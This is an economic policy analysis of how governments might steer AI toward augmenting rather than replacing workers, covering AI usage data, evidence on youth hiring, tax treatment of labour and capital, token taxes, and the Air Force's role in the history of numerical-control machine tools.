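Governments that want to favor augmenting AI need some way to recognize it. Software can't be sorted by its physical parts, as engines can, but companies that run AI models keep transcripts of what people ask them to do. Researchers can therefore study how people use a tool as well as what its maker intended.

### How people use Claude

The most detailed public data come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its Economic Index, a series of reports that began in 2025, uses Claude to sort samples of anonymized conversations into five types. Anthropic counts two of these types as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a task, such as translating a document. In a "feedback loop", the user might ask for an edited email and then for a more casual version. In the other three types, which Anthropic counts as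 augmentation, the user works through a task with Claude over several rounds, asks it to explain something or asks it to check finished work.

Anthropic (2026), in *Economic primitives*, gives the shares for Claude.ai, its chat website. A few percent of conversations fit neither category.

| Sample | Augmentation | Automation | Directive conversations alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
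| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

By February 2026 the augmentation share had risen slightly to 53%, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication. Anthropic thinks new features, such as file creation and memory of earlier conversations, may explain the swing back toward augmentation in late 2025. If so, changes to the product moved the measure by several points in three months.

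Businesses can also build Claude into their own software through a programming interface (API). In 2025 Anthropic classed 77% of this business use as automation. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Learning curves* that the automation share of API traffic "decreased sharply" in February 2026. At the time, Claude Code, an agent that can write and test software on its own for long periods, was taking over coding work that people used to do in the chat window. Claude Code splits one job into many small requests, and the classifier labels each request separately. PPC Land attributes the drop to this kind of change in classification. Measured automation therefore probably fell because people had switched to a more autonomous tool.

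Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its June report that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. The report rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, but gives no overall split between automation and augmentation. Claude Code sessions score 0.37 points higher on average than chats and sessions in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the gap arises because people delegate more of the same task to Claude Code. The typical chat that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session has a single human prompt. The gap shrinks but remains when both products run the same class of model, so the product built around a model affects how people use it.

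Other companies' figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Harvard sorted messages into asking, doing and expressing, and found that about half were asking and 40% were doing. Asking for advice resembles what Anthropic calls augmentation, but the two sets of categories don't match. Microsoft researchers Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues write in *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) that augmentation dominates AI use today. Their examples include drafting emails and summarizing documents, but Anthropic would class many of those requests as directive, and therefore as automation.

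The deeper problem is that these labels, which Anthropic explains as collaborating with Claude or delegating to it, describe a conversation rather than its effect on jobs. A manager who delegates expense reports may be freeing up time for better work, while one who collaborates with Claude on a market analysis may be doing the job of an analyst the company would otherwise have hired.

### Do the labels predict what happens to jobs?

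The best evidence that the labels are related to employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford. They used records of American employers from the payroll company ADP. After generative AI spread, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones, even after they accounted for firm-wide shocks. They then used the Economic Index to separate occupations in which people mostly use Claude to automate tasks from those in which they mostly use it to augment their work. Employment of young workers fell in the first group but not in the second.

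Supporters of steering would hope to see this, but it doesn't show that the labels are accurate. In the same period, interest rates rose and technology companies reversed their pandemic hiring, which may have hit young coders and customer service staff hardest. The usage data also come from one company's customers and date from after the decline began. Neely (2026) notes in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, a summary of the Stanford findings, that the researchers leave open how much of the gap AI caused and that the gap comes mostly from weaker hiring.

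Anthropic's economists found something similar using "observed exposure", a measure of how much of an occupation's work people already do with AI. They saw little evidence of large-scale unemployment but slower hiring of young people in exposed occupations, according to People Matters' *AI yet to disrupt jobs at scale, Anthropic study finds*.

The main challenge comes from Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had saved users about 3% of their time, but the effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out an average effect larger than 1%. The Danish and American findings do not necessarily conflict. The Danish survey covered people who already had jobs, so its main comparison could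 not show whether employers were hiring fewer graduates. The data also end in 2024, before agents were common, and Danish employers may have reacted differently from American ones.

### How a helpful tool can shrink hiring

Hiring can fall steeply without anyone losing a job. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, 15 of whom leave each year, and its sales are growing by 15%. Without AI it would need 115 people, so it would hire 30. If AI makes everyone 25% more productive, it needs only 92 (115 / 1.25), so it hires 7. That is less than a quarter as many openings, yet a transcript of any of those 92 people using AI could look like pure augmentation.

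Something like this is happening at companies that use Claude. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 American customers. According to Neely, two-thirds were hiring less because of AI, and only two described eliminating a position that someone held. Ten hired more, mainly to introduce the tools. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Another decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now query its databases themselves. Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the interviewers chose companies for variety, so these counts don't describe the economy as a whole. All 58 are also paying customers of Anthropic, which conducted the interviews.

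Anthropic has also studied its own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that individual employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools. By August 2026, employees' agents logged six hours of work for every hour the employees worked. Over the same period, junior people fell from 27% of technical hires to 9%, and from 21% of technical staff to 14%, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. The company had tripled in size in a year. If its technical staff tripled too, it still employed about twice as many juniors as before. An employer that wasn't growing would employ a third fewer juniors after the same fall in their share of staff.

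In an April survey at Anthropic, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. This is unusually direct evidence, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that outside researchers told the Guardian they had doubts about the study's motives and framing. The study appeared shortly before the company's expected stock market listing, and a company that sells agents benefits if investors believe that agents do a great deal of work.

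Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their usage and found that those who delegated most to AI were the most optimistic about their pay, their job security and their chances of finding another job. They were also more likely to say that AI had made their skills more valuable. They may well be right about their own prospects, but the respondents were far from typical workers. About 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American employees, and only 12% were women. On average, respondents also worried more about other people's jobs than their own, and more than a third thought a junior colleague had a greater than 60% chance of losing their job within a year.

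### The same model, a different job

People can use the same model as a coach or as a substitute. In an experiment on creative work by Chen and Chan, non-experts who wrote their own drafts and used a language model for feedback came closer to expert quality. Experts who let the model write the draft did worse, because its text anchored their thinking. Such benefits depend on who uses the model and how, so they can't be predicted from the model alone.

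*The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) develops this into a theory in which an AI tool is a potential coworker that produces a fixed mix of tasks and needs supervision. Supervision takes the worker's time, so the tool is worth using only if an hour of supervising it produces more value than an hour of unaided work. That value depends on each task's shadow price, which is how much the worker's output would rise if a little more of that task got done. Shadow prices depend on the worker's skills and what the job requires.

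Suppose an AI tool drafts 10 pages for each hour a lawyer spends supervising it, and that two lawyers can each write 5 pages an hour unaided. The first is a litigator, for whom an extra page is worth $20 and an hour of her own best mix of work is worth $120. Supervising the tool yields $200 an hour, so she uses it. The second mostly advises clients, so an extra page is worth $8 to him and an hour of his own best mix of work is worth $100. Supervising the tool yields $80 an hour, so he doesn't use it, even though it drafts twice as fast as he does.

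If the tool improves to 13 pages an hour, the adviser's return rises to $104 and the adviser starts using it too. Koren and colleagues find that adoption can spread quickly because a small improvement makes a tool worth using for many combinations of worker and job at once. A worker does best by using a tool for part of the day when it is good enough to be worth using but not good enough to use all the time.

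In this model, a tool's effect depends on both the job and the worker who holds it, so nobody can judge the effect without knowing both. An agency that approved the drafting tool based on a trial with litigators would know little about how it affects advisers, and the trial's findings would be out of date after the next upgrade. The model also makes the problem look easier than it is, because it takes each worker's job as given and assumes that the worker simply maximizes output, which leaves out wages, hiring and any conflict with an employer. A tool that passes the model's test makes the worker more productive, but more productive workers can still lose pay, as the electricians with better cable strippers did.

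### What the employer wants from it

Acemoglu and colleagues accept that most real technologies combine elements of several of their five categories. Classification is harder still when they compare Empowerment Companion, the assistant for cleaners, with Amazon Flex, the app that manages delivery drivers, because the two differ mostly in what the employer wants. Both can tell a worker what to do next and check the result. The same assistant could coach cleaners if they were free to ignore its advice, or act more like a foreman if their supervisor received a score after every room.

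Anthropic's interviews suggest that employers' purposes vary in this way. Some managers used AI-generated reports on workloads and error rates to ask staff in real time why they had slowed down, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026). At one company, employees avoided telling an executive that AI saved them ten hours a week, because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. Among the uses with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output, 19% cut its costs and 7% benefited employees directly. Only 1% gave employees more rest.

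Inspectors could check some of what separates augmenting AI from replacing AI, including whether a tool reports on individual workers, whether a worker can overrule it without penalty, and who decides what to do with the time it saves. A label attached to the software when it goes on sale would miss these facts because they depend on the workplace.

### Scoring teams instead of machines

Developers compare their models mainly on benchmarks, standard tests that usually measure an AI working alone against a human baseline. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this pushes research toward replacing people. They want developers to test how well people and AI work together, measuring the quality of the work, what the person learns, whether the person trusts the AI to the right degree and how well the pair recovers from misunderstandings. Andreas Haupt and Brynjolfsson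 earlier proposed "centaur evaluations", which would pair AI with recruited online workers and use randomized trials to find out which changes to the AI help the team.

Some evidence suggests that testing AI alone and testing it with people favor different AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that making an AI more accurate on its own can make the human-AI team worse, because people find it harder to predict when the AI will be wrong. They also cite a case in which people and AI together judged medical evidence with 89% to 96% accuracy, better than either did alone.

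The obvious objection to testing AI with people is that recruiting them takes weeks, while a developer can run an automatic benchmark overnight. Kulveit and colleagues would keep tests of the AI alone for basic screening, then use AI models that imitate human partners, and save trials with real people for systems close to release. They concede that simulated partners probably understate human bias and fatigue.

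A high team score is also weak evidence that the person still matters. Suppose a person scores 60 on a test, an AI scores 80 and the two together score 90, so the person adds 10 points. If the next model scores 90 alone and 92 with a person, the team has improved but the person adds only 2, and an employer has much less reason to pay for them. A benchmark meant to reward augmentation would have to score the gap between the team and the AI alone, as well as the team's result. It still wouldn't show whether an office needs one such person or five, but it would give developers a target they could measure before release, which the other remedies don't.

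### Asking workers and checking afterward

Another approach is to ask workers which tasks they want to hand over. In 2025, Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations and found that they welcomed automation for about 46% of the tasks in the survey, often to free time for more valuable work. Anthropic's users also had mixed wishes when asked what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Over half described working with AI on something meaningful, and just over half hoped it would take over the tedious parts of their jobs.

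These surveys could help developers avoid building tools that people will resent. They are a poor guide to wages, because a tedious task may be the reason a job exists. The junior analyst might gladly give up writing database queries, but writing them also teaches a junior to question the results. In an earlier study of Anthropic's engineers, one said that junior colleagues now came to them with questions less often. The surveys also reach only people who have the job today, not those who would have been hired next.

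Audits after deployment would look at what happened to jobs. Anthropic's study of its own workforce is a rough model. It combined hiring records, logs of AI use, measures of output and interviews, and it showed the fall in junior hiring even though total employment was growing. An auditor with the same records from many employers could compare departments that got a tool early with similar ones that got it late. The audit would have to count vacancies that companies never advertised, as Neely recommends to company boards, because counting only layoffs would have missed most of the change at the 58 companies.

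An audit comes too late to guide the design of the tool it examines, though developers might build differently if they expected one. It also misses jobs lost at rival firms, which is the same problem that makes studies of robots in individual companies hard to interpret. Its main advantage is that nobody has to decide whether the software augments or replaces workers. But the auditor still has to separate the tool's effect from that of a weak market or higher interest rates, and economists with years of payroll data have not yet done that for young workers.

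## Taxes on labor, machines and AI

A government can use taxes to make people cheaper to hire relative to software, without deciding whether any particular tool augments or replaces them. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that American taxes take about 25.5% of what employers pay for additional labor, but about 5% of the return on additional software and equipment. If these estimates are right, the US tax code already steers firms toward machines.

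### How the gap grew

Both figures are effective tax rates, meaning the tax on one more unit of labor or capital after deductions, credits and depreciation rules. For labor, the rate measures the gap between what the employer pays and what the job is worth to the worker. Suppose an employer spends $100 on a worker, $91 on salary and $9 on health insurance and pension contributions. Payroll taxes of 15.3% and an average income tax of about 10% take $23 of the salary. The benefits are tax-free, but Acemoglu and colleagues assume that workers value them at only 65 cents on the dollar, so another $3 is lost. The total of $26 is close to their estimate. They get 33.5% if they also count the public benefits that people lose when they take a job.

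The effective tax rate on machines depends mostly on how quickly a company can deduct the purchase from its taxable profit. Suppose a company pays 21% corporate tax and buys a $100 machine. If it can deduct the full price at once, its tax bill falls by $21, so it puts up only $79 of its own money. The government later takes 21% of what the machine earns. The company has paid 79% of the cost for 79% of the earnings, so its rate of return is the same as if there were no corporate tax, and only the taxes its shareholders pay remain. If the company borrows the money, it can also deduct the interest, and the effective rate can fall below zero.

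Companies used to have to spread most deductions for software and equipment over several years. In 2002 Congress let them deduct an extra 30% of the cost in the first year, known as bonus depreciation. It later raised the share to 50%, then to 100% from 2018. The effective tax rate on software and equipment fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax law, while the rate on labor hardly changed. Faster deductions account for about half of the decline. Corporate taxes also fell, from an average of 35% of profits in 2000 to 17.5% in 2018.

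### Hiring a person or buying software

Suppose a firm needs to process more insurance claims. It could hire someone who will do the job for $40,000 a year after tax, or buy software for $180,000 that does the same work. Each year the software loses about $42,000 of its value, at the depreciation rate Acemoglu and colleagues use, and has to earn investors about $8,000 after tax.

| Tax on labor | Tax on the return to software | Yearly cost of the person | Yearly cost of the software | Cheaper choice |
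|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $40,000 | $50,000 | Person |
| 25.5% | 5% | $53,700 | $50,400 | Software |
| 25.5% | 25.5% | $53,700 | $52,700 | Software |
| 18.2% | 26.7% | $48,900 | $52,900 | Person |

Current taxes make the software cheaper for the firm than the worker, even though the software costs $10,000 a year more than the worker needs to be paid. This is wasteful if the worker then stops working, because software costing $50,000 has replaced work that the worker would have done for $40,000. If the worker instead finds another job and produces $53,700 of value there, the firm was right to buy the software.

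The third row shows a problem with the proposal by Acemoglu and colleagues to tax hiring, training, equipment and software at the same marginal rate. The tax on software falls only on the $8,000 return, about a sixth of the software's yearly cost, while the tax on labor falls on all of the worker's pay. Equal rates would matter more for long-lived machines, because the return is a larger part of their cost.

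Many firms also rent AI by the month and deduct the fee right away, as they do wages. The tax break on equipment therefore reaches them only if it lowers their supplier's computer costs and the supplier passes on the saving.

### The best rates, according to the model

The last row of the table uses the tax rates that Acemoglu and colleagues consider best. They follow the standard principle of taxing most heavily whatever people will keep supplying anyway. They assume that a 10% rise in after-tax pay increases work by about 7%, and that a 10% rise in the after-tax return increases capital by about 6.5%. These similar responses would justify similar tax rates. But Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that the average job pays about 15% more than the worker's time is worth, which means that too few people work. The best rate is therefore lower on labor (18.2%) than on capital (26.7%).

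Moving to these rates from those of the 2010s, when the tax on equipment was 10%, would raise employment by 4% and the labor share by 0.8 percentage points. People would be better off by the equivalent of only a 0.4% increase in their consumption, partly because those who work more give up time they value.

In the simulations, cutting the tax on equipment from 20% to 10% raised employment by 1%, at a cost to the government of about $163,000 per job. Spending the same money on lower labor taxes would have raised employment by 3.6%, at about $46,000 per job.

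If Congress would not change either rate, Acemoglu and colleagues would add a tax of about 10% on machines doing tasks in which people still have an advantage. Firms would then automate one of these tasks only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10%. The software in the example saves about 6%, so the firm would hire the person. In the model, the tax raises employment by 1.1% and the labor share by 1.9 points. Output falls by only 0.1%, because the automation the tax prevents would have saved very little.

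The best version of this policy taxes machines less overall. When the government can change the tax on capital but not the tax on labor, the optimal policy in the model cuts the capital rate from 10% to 8.4% and raises the automation tax to about 13%. The lower capital rate encourages firms to buy more machines for work to which machines are clearly better suited, and this raises the demand for people in other tasks.

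### Disputes over the estimates

The recommended rates depend heavily on how much capital investors would withhold if the government taxed it more. Zwick (2020), in *Comments on "Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?"*, notes that capital is usually thought to respond more strongly than labor. A study of the first round of bonus depreciation implies responses at least ten times as strong as the one in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues. When they presented the paper at a conference, Robert Hall argued that the response could be infinite, which would put the best capital tax at around 10%. Acemoglu replied that the best evidence puts the elasticity near 0.7. Even Hall's figure is twice the current rate on software and equipment, so the finding that the rate should rise is more secure than the size of the increase.

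Zwick also noted that the model includes a flaw in the labor market but not in the capital market, although many firms struggle to borrow. When Acemoglu and colleagues added an equally large flaw to the capital market, the gains from better taxes fell by about half.

Zwick also objects that bonus depreciation changes when a company takes its deductions, not how much it deducts. Suppose a company would otherwise deduct the price of a $100 machine at $20 a year for five years. At the 4.4% return that Acemoglu and colleagues assume, deducting it all at once is worth only about $1.70. But this is a lot compared with the machine's profit after depreciation, and by their formula it cuts the corporate tax on that profit from about 8% to zero. An effective tax rate can therefore fall a long way while the cost of the machine falls by less than 2%. A firm choosing between a machine and a person compares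 their total costs, so the gap between 25.5% and 5% exaggerates the influence of equipment tax breaks.

The economist Olivier Blanchard was disappointed by the lack of direct evidence that relative taxes affect automation, and suggested comparing countries and industries with different tax rates. Zwick thinks trade and offshoring reduced the labor share more than automation did, and that investment incentives in the early 1980s were more generous than recent ones. Lawrence Katz, in a comment published with the paper, added that American workers have lost bargaining power. If this reduced workers' rents, firms now have less reason to automate too much, which could offset the effect of lower taxes on machines.

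### What equipment tax breaks did to jobs

Economists have since tested whether cheaper equipment leads firms to cut jobs. *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) uses confidential census records on American factories from 1997 to 2011. Bonus depreciation saves companies the most on equipment they would otherwise deduct slowly, so the study compares the third of factories that gained most with the rest. The two groups had followed similar trends before the policy began.

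Investment at the favored factories rose by 15.8% relative to the others. By 2011 they employed 9.5% more people overall and 11.5% more production workers. Average earnings fell by 2.7% because the factories hired more young and less educated workers, who earn less. Curtis and colleagues attribute 90% of the additional production jobs to lower costs, which let the factories expand. They conclude that the tax break did not lead factories to replace workers with machines.

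This is the strongest evidence against the view that cheap capital is bad for workers. The job gains also appear in data for whole industries within states, so they probably don't come just from factories taking business from nearby rivals. But neither factory productivity nor pay rose, so the policy created jobs without making workers' skills more valuable.

Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato (2019), in *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior*, compared American counties whose industries benefited from the tax break to different degrees. They put its cost at about $53,000 per job, far below the $163,000 in the simulations and close to the $46,000 for a labor tax cut. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the simulations cover all the cuts in capital taxes and the local estimate may miss jobs lost in other counties. But the advantage of cutting labor taxes could be much smaller than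 the model implies.

The results are less reassuring for office work. Section 179 of the US tax code lets small businesses deduct the cost of equipment and software immediately, up to a limit. Congress raised the limit from $24,000 in 2002 to $500,000 in 2010, but not every state did the same for its own taxes. *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine‐Task Jobs* (Tuzel and Zhang, 2021) compared eligible firms with ineligible ones when states expanded the incentive. Eligible firms hired more skilled workers at once, then cut routine jobs within two years. Their total employment did not clearly change.

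In a 2018 draft, Tuzel and Zhang found that when a state raised its limit on immediate tax deductions for equipment by $250,000, skilled employment at eligible firms rose by about 3.5% and routine employment fell by 6%. The routine job losses came later, so a study of an AI tax break that ended after a year would find mostly the new jobs.

These findings differ partly because the studies cover different investments. Curtis and colleagues studied factories, where a new machine often needs an operator. Tuzel and Zhang studied small businesses in all industries and used computers, which are closer to AI than factory machines are, as their main measure of investment. The routine workers in their study included bank tellers and tax preparers, but AI can also do some of the work of the skilled employees these firms hired.

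### From buying to inventing

Tax breaks for buyers can also affect what equipment makers invent. Yang (2026), in *The Indirect Effect of Investment-based Tax Policy on Innovation Efforts*, compared companies that make equipment mainly for businesses, which could use a tax break called bonus depreciation, with companies that also sell to consumers, who could not. After the tax break began, the companies selling mainly to businesses filed fewer patents and shifted from radical inventions toward small improvements. Demand for their existing products had jumped, so improving those products was more profitable than developing new ones.

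This suggests that a temporary subsidy for buying today's pro-worker tools could also lead developers to refine those tools instead of inventing better ones. The finding doesn't show that the tax break led to more automation, because Yang did not sort patents by whether they automate work.

Taxes may also have lasting effects on invention. Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model so that technology companies choose between developing automation and creating new tasks, but earn only part of the value of their inventions. If past tax breaks have already pushed research toward automation, fixing the tax rates does not fully correct the direction of research. The government may also need to subsidize the creation of new tasks, much as climate policy combines a carbon tax with clean research subsidies. They do not estimate how large that subsidy should be.

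### What the 2025 law changed

Bonus depreciation had been shrinking since 2023. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 restored the 100% deduction and made it permanent for equipment and software that companies acquired after January 19, 2025. Companies no longer have to rush purchases before the deduction expires, so Yang's results on temporary surges in demand may not apply.

The law also required companies, from 2022, to spread the cost of domestic research, including programmers' pay, over five years. They could deduct only a tenth of it in the first year. A start-up that took in $1 million and spent it all on programmers therefore owed tax as if it had made a $900,000 profit. The 2025 law let companies deduct domestic research immediately again, but they must still spread the cost of foreign research over 15 years.

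The two changes affect labor differently. Letting companies deduct equipment costs immediately makes machines cheaper, including the chips and servers that run AI. Letting them deduct research costs immediately mostly makes it cheaper to employ researchers and programmers in the United States. The research deduction applies equally to a tool that trains mechanics and one that replaces them, so it speeds up invention without favoring either kind of tool.

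The MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (October 2026) gives 25.5% and 5% as the current rates, but these are the 2020 estimates. The 5% figure assumed full immediate deduction, which the 2025 law made permanent, so it is probably still close for equipment.

### Comparing the options

| Policy | What it would mainly change | How firms could avoid or exploit it | Cost in productivity |
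|---|---|---|---|
| Lower payroll taxes | Whom firms hire and what they buy | Owners could relabel profits as pay | Low, but another tax has to replace the revenue |
| Equal treatment of training and machines | Whether firms train people | Firms could relabel ordinary expenses as training | Low, and possibly a gain |
| Smaller automation credits | What firms buy | Firms could claim a different credit | Low if the cut is small |
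| Robot or automation tax | What firms buy | Firms could relabel machines or move production abroad | Low at first, but higher if it blocks useful inventions |
| Token tax | Who pays for public programs | Firms could run AI on their own computers | Makes helpful tools more expensive too |

In the claims example, a payroll tax cut would make the person cheaper than the software if it lowered the tax on labor from 25.5% to below about 20.7%. That would mean cutting roughly a third of the payroll tax, which pays for Social Security and much of Medicare. If the software cost $25,000 a year, the firm would buy it even with no tax on labor. Katz prefers wage subsidies for the workers most at risk, which would cost less but require officials to identify those workers. One country's tax cut would probably do little to redirect invention, because developers sell worldwide.

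Companies can generally deduct ordinary training costs right away, much as they can with equipment. The main difference is that when training makes a worker more productive and leads to a raise, the government taxes the raise as pay. When Acemoglu and colleagues allowed for people responding to lower taxes by learning more skills, their estimate of the best tax on labor fell to 16.9%. A tax credit for training could offset part of the tax on raises. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have proposed a credit for 30% of a company's AI-training expenses, up to $2,500 per employee each year (Osmonbekov 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). But the credit would cover skills such as writing prompts, so a company could use it to train a few people to run software that replaces their colleagues.

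In 2017 South Korea reduced a tax credit for companies that invested in automation equipment. Newspapers called this the world's first robot tax, although it only made a subsidy smaller. The credit had been worth 3% to 7% of the investment, depending on the company's size, and the government cut it by up to two percentage points. For a large company, the cost of a $100 machine after the credit rose from $97 to $99. The change was easy to administer because the tax office already had a list of qualifying equipment, but a 2% increase in price would change few investment decisions and give robot makers little reason to invent something else.

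The best robot tax rate is low in most models. The automation tax in the 2020 paper would be harder to collect than a simple tax on robots. Tax officials can tell a building from a machine or software, but Katz doubts that they can tell which tasks each machine takes over. Companies already hire consultants to relabel parts of buildings as equipment that qualifies for bonus depreciation, and Zwick expects an automation tax to create similar work for accountants. Acemoglu agreed that the practicality of the automation tax needs more thought, and said that cutting payroll taxes and the subsidy to capital would help even without it.

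An automation tax could also block inventions that look unimpressive at first. Katz gives the example of self-driving long-haul trucks, which might replace many drivers while saving little money. If they led to better highways and much cheaper transport, they could create new markets and more local trucking jobs. He also cites evidence from France that automation raised employment in industries facing foreign competition, where an automation tax could reduce it.

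The token tax raises fewer classification problems because it covers every use of AI. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process. Under a bill that Representatives Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee introduced in August 2026, large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever is higher. The rates would increase as unemployment rose above 5%. Osmonbekov reports that the money would pay for jobs in areas such as housing construction, child care and elder care.

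For a company that sells its tokens at full price, 3% of revenue is the larger amount. The token rule would matter for companies that give AI away or sell it well below its value. If an AI company passed the whole 3% on to its customers, a firm spending $50,000 a year on AI would pay about $1,500 more. In the claims example, the software would still be cheaper than the person, so the tax would raise money without changing the firm's decision. The tax would also raise the prices of an AI adviser for nurses and software that replaces claims clerks by the same percentage, so it would give developers no reason to prefer one over the other.

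The token tax is therefore mostly a way to share income, and most of its benefit to workers would come from the jobs it pays for. Firms could presumably avoid it by running freely available models on their own computers, and they would have more reason to do so as the rate rose. Linking the rate to unemployment would also raise the tax in an ordinary recession, even if AI had nothing to do with the layoffs, adding costs for businesses that were already struggling.

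## Public research money and government purchasing

Lower taxes on hiring make every machine a little less attractive. Research grants and purchase orders are more selective, because the government decides which projects to fund and which products to buy. A grant lowers the cost of one line of research, while a large order guarantees a buyer for the result.

Suppose an AI tool for nurses would cost a company $20 million to develop and has a one-in-four chance of working. If it works, the company will earn $60 million from hospitals. Its expected earnings are $15 million, so it drops the idea. A $6 million grant would cut its cost to $14 million and make the project worthwhile. The government could instead promise orders that add $24 million to the earnings from a working tool, raising the company's expected earnings to $21 million.

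Either policy costs the government about $6 million on average. With the grant, the government loses the money if the research fails. With the order, it pays only for a tool that works, but it has to describe that tool in advance, and the company has to raise the full $20 million. Grants therefore suit early research and small firms short of cash, while orders suit products that buyers can already describe, such as solar power, for which Germany guaranteed prices.

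### Two ways to automate a machinist

The US government has used both research money and purchasing to shape a technology that replaced skilled workers. After the Second World War, engineers had two ways to automate the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts. In record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape, then replayed them to make copies. In numerical control, a programmer worked from the blueprint and wrote every movement as numbers, without a machinist. In *Forces of Production*, a history first published in 1984, Noble (2011) compares record-playback to a piano that reproduces a pianist's performance and numerical control to a loom that follows punched cards.

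General Electric had a working record-playback system in 1947, a year after its workers won a bitter national strike. The system could repeat a machinist's movements to within a thousandth of an inch.

Numerical control came from John Parsons, a manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades. He used punched-card machines to calculate the blades' curves and wanted to feed the numbers straight to the cutting tool. *Continuous Path* (Hamilton, 1997), a thesis on automation in Britain, reports that he took the idea to the Air Force in June 1949 and received a $200,000 contract. Engineers at MIT soon took over the project and demonstrated a machine in 1952.

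By 1955, the demonstrations hadn't persuaded a single aerospace firm to buy a system with its own money, and the Air Force was paying, directly or indirectly, for most of the little development that industry was doing. It was also stockpiling machine tools for a future war, and officials changed the specifications for some of the largest so that they would run on numerical control instead of copying a template. The Air Force acquired 105 of these machines, including 42 older ones that it paid to convert, put them in its contractors' factories, and paid the contractors to learn to use them. By then the public had spent more than $62 million on the technology.

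This money affected the design of the machines as well as their number. Lockheed had planned to use record-playback on a machine for cutting aircraft skins, but in 1953 the machine's manufacturer, using Air Force money, turned to MIT for a numerical system. The Air Force also paid MIT to lead the development of APT, a programming language that could handle the most complicated aircraft parts but needed a large IBM computer. In 1958 an aircraft industry committee looked at a rival system that ran on smaller computers and suited smaller companies. The Air Force did little to support such systems, and government agencies later made APT a condition of many contracts.

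This made the technology expensive for everybody else. One business magazine had predicted that by 1963 half of all new machine tools would use numerical control. In 1973 fewer than 1% of the machine tools in American factories did. According to congressional testimony in 1971, 95% of small businesses didn't own a numerically controlled tool.

### Did the Air Force choose against the machinists?

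Noble argues that record-playback lost because it left production in the hands of skilled workers, while managers, engineers and the military preferred a system they could control from an office. When the Air Force and its partners announced APT in 1959, a general said that it would "do away with the services of many technicians and machinists". In 1968 a consultant to British trade unions found that machinists kept control of their work, and their old pay scale, only where they still programmed the machines themselves. This is the best evidence that the choice of system mattered to workers, but its findings on record-playback cover only six machines.

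Hamilton thinks Noble selected evidence to support this thesis, and gives several reasons a buyer might have preferred numerical control anyway. Record-playback copied the machinist's mistakes as well as the skill. It could not move a tool in more directions at once than a person could, which ruled out some turbine and aircraft parts. It also required someone to make the recording, and firms expected a programmer to cost less than several machinists.

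A 1963 survey of 17 British users supports part of this. By Hamilton's figures, the jobs they reported cost on average about half as much with numerical control as with their previous methods, and every job was cheaper. But the survey compared numerical control with ordinary machine tools, so it doesn't show whether record-playback would have saved as much. Noble estimates that record-playback could have handled more than 90% of metalworking.

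British firms also had no Air Force orders, yet three of the four that developed automatic controls in the 1950s chose numerical control. The fourth, Alfred Herbert, built a record-playback prototype, abandoned it and was selling numerically controlled machines by 1964. This suggests that numerical control had real advantages, but the evidence is weaker because the firms were responding to enthusiastic reports of the American machines.

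The timing also fits poorly with Noble's account, because General Electric had already failed to sell record-playback when the Air Force placed its big order. Lowell Holmes, one of the engineers who built the system, concluded that "no one wanted it". Potential buyers distrusted its 200 electronic tubes and complained that errors added up between recording and playback. The company offered it only to machine-tool makers, not to the small workshops that might have found it most useful. Holmes's boss said that only the Air Force had enough influence to push the toolmakers into something like this, but it wanted something else.

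Air Force money therefore explains the timing and high cost of numerical control better than it explains why record-playback lost. Noble could not fully examine the Air Force's motives because it had destroyed important records before he began. Other historians were divided over his book. The obituary *David F. Noble* (2011) reports that Carroll Pursell expected it to become a classic, while David Brody attacked its "dogmatism" and Merritt Roe Smith admired the research but thought the book neglected economic explanations.

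Record-playback wasn't clearly a pro-worker technology either. General Electric's engineers promoted it as a way to multiply the work of a few outstanding machinists and hire lower-paid workers to mind the machines. The choice was between two kinds of automation, and record-playback would have kept machinists in charge, but fewer of them.

The effect of numerical control on skill is also disputed. In letters published by the *New York Review of Books*, Kuttner and Fallows both questioned whether it had degraded work. Kuttner, who ran a company in the business, wrote that aerospace firms had fewer than 10% of the machines by then, and that in small workshops the machinist had become more like an architect. He had an interest in saying so, but computers had become much cheaper since the 1950s, and small firms could buy equipment that the Air Force's standard had once made too expensive for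 them.

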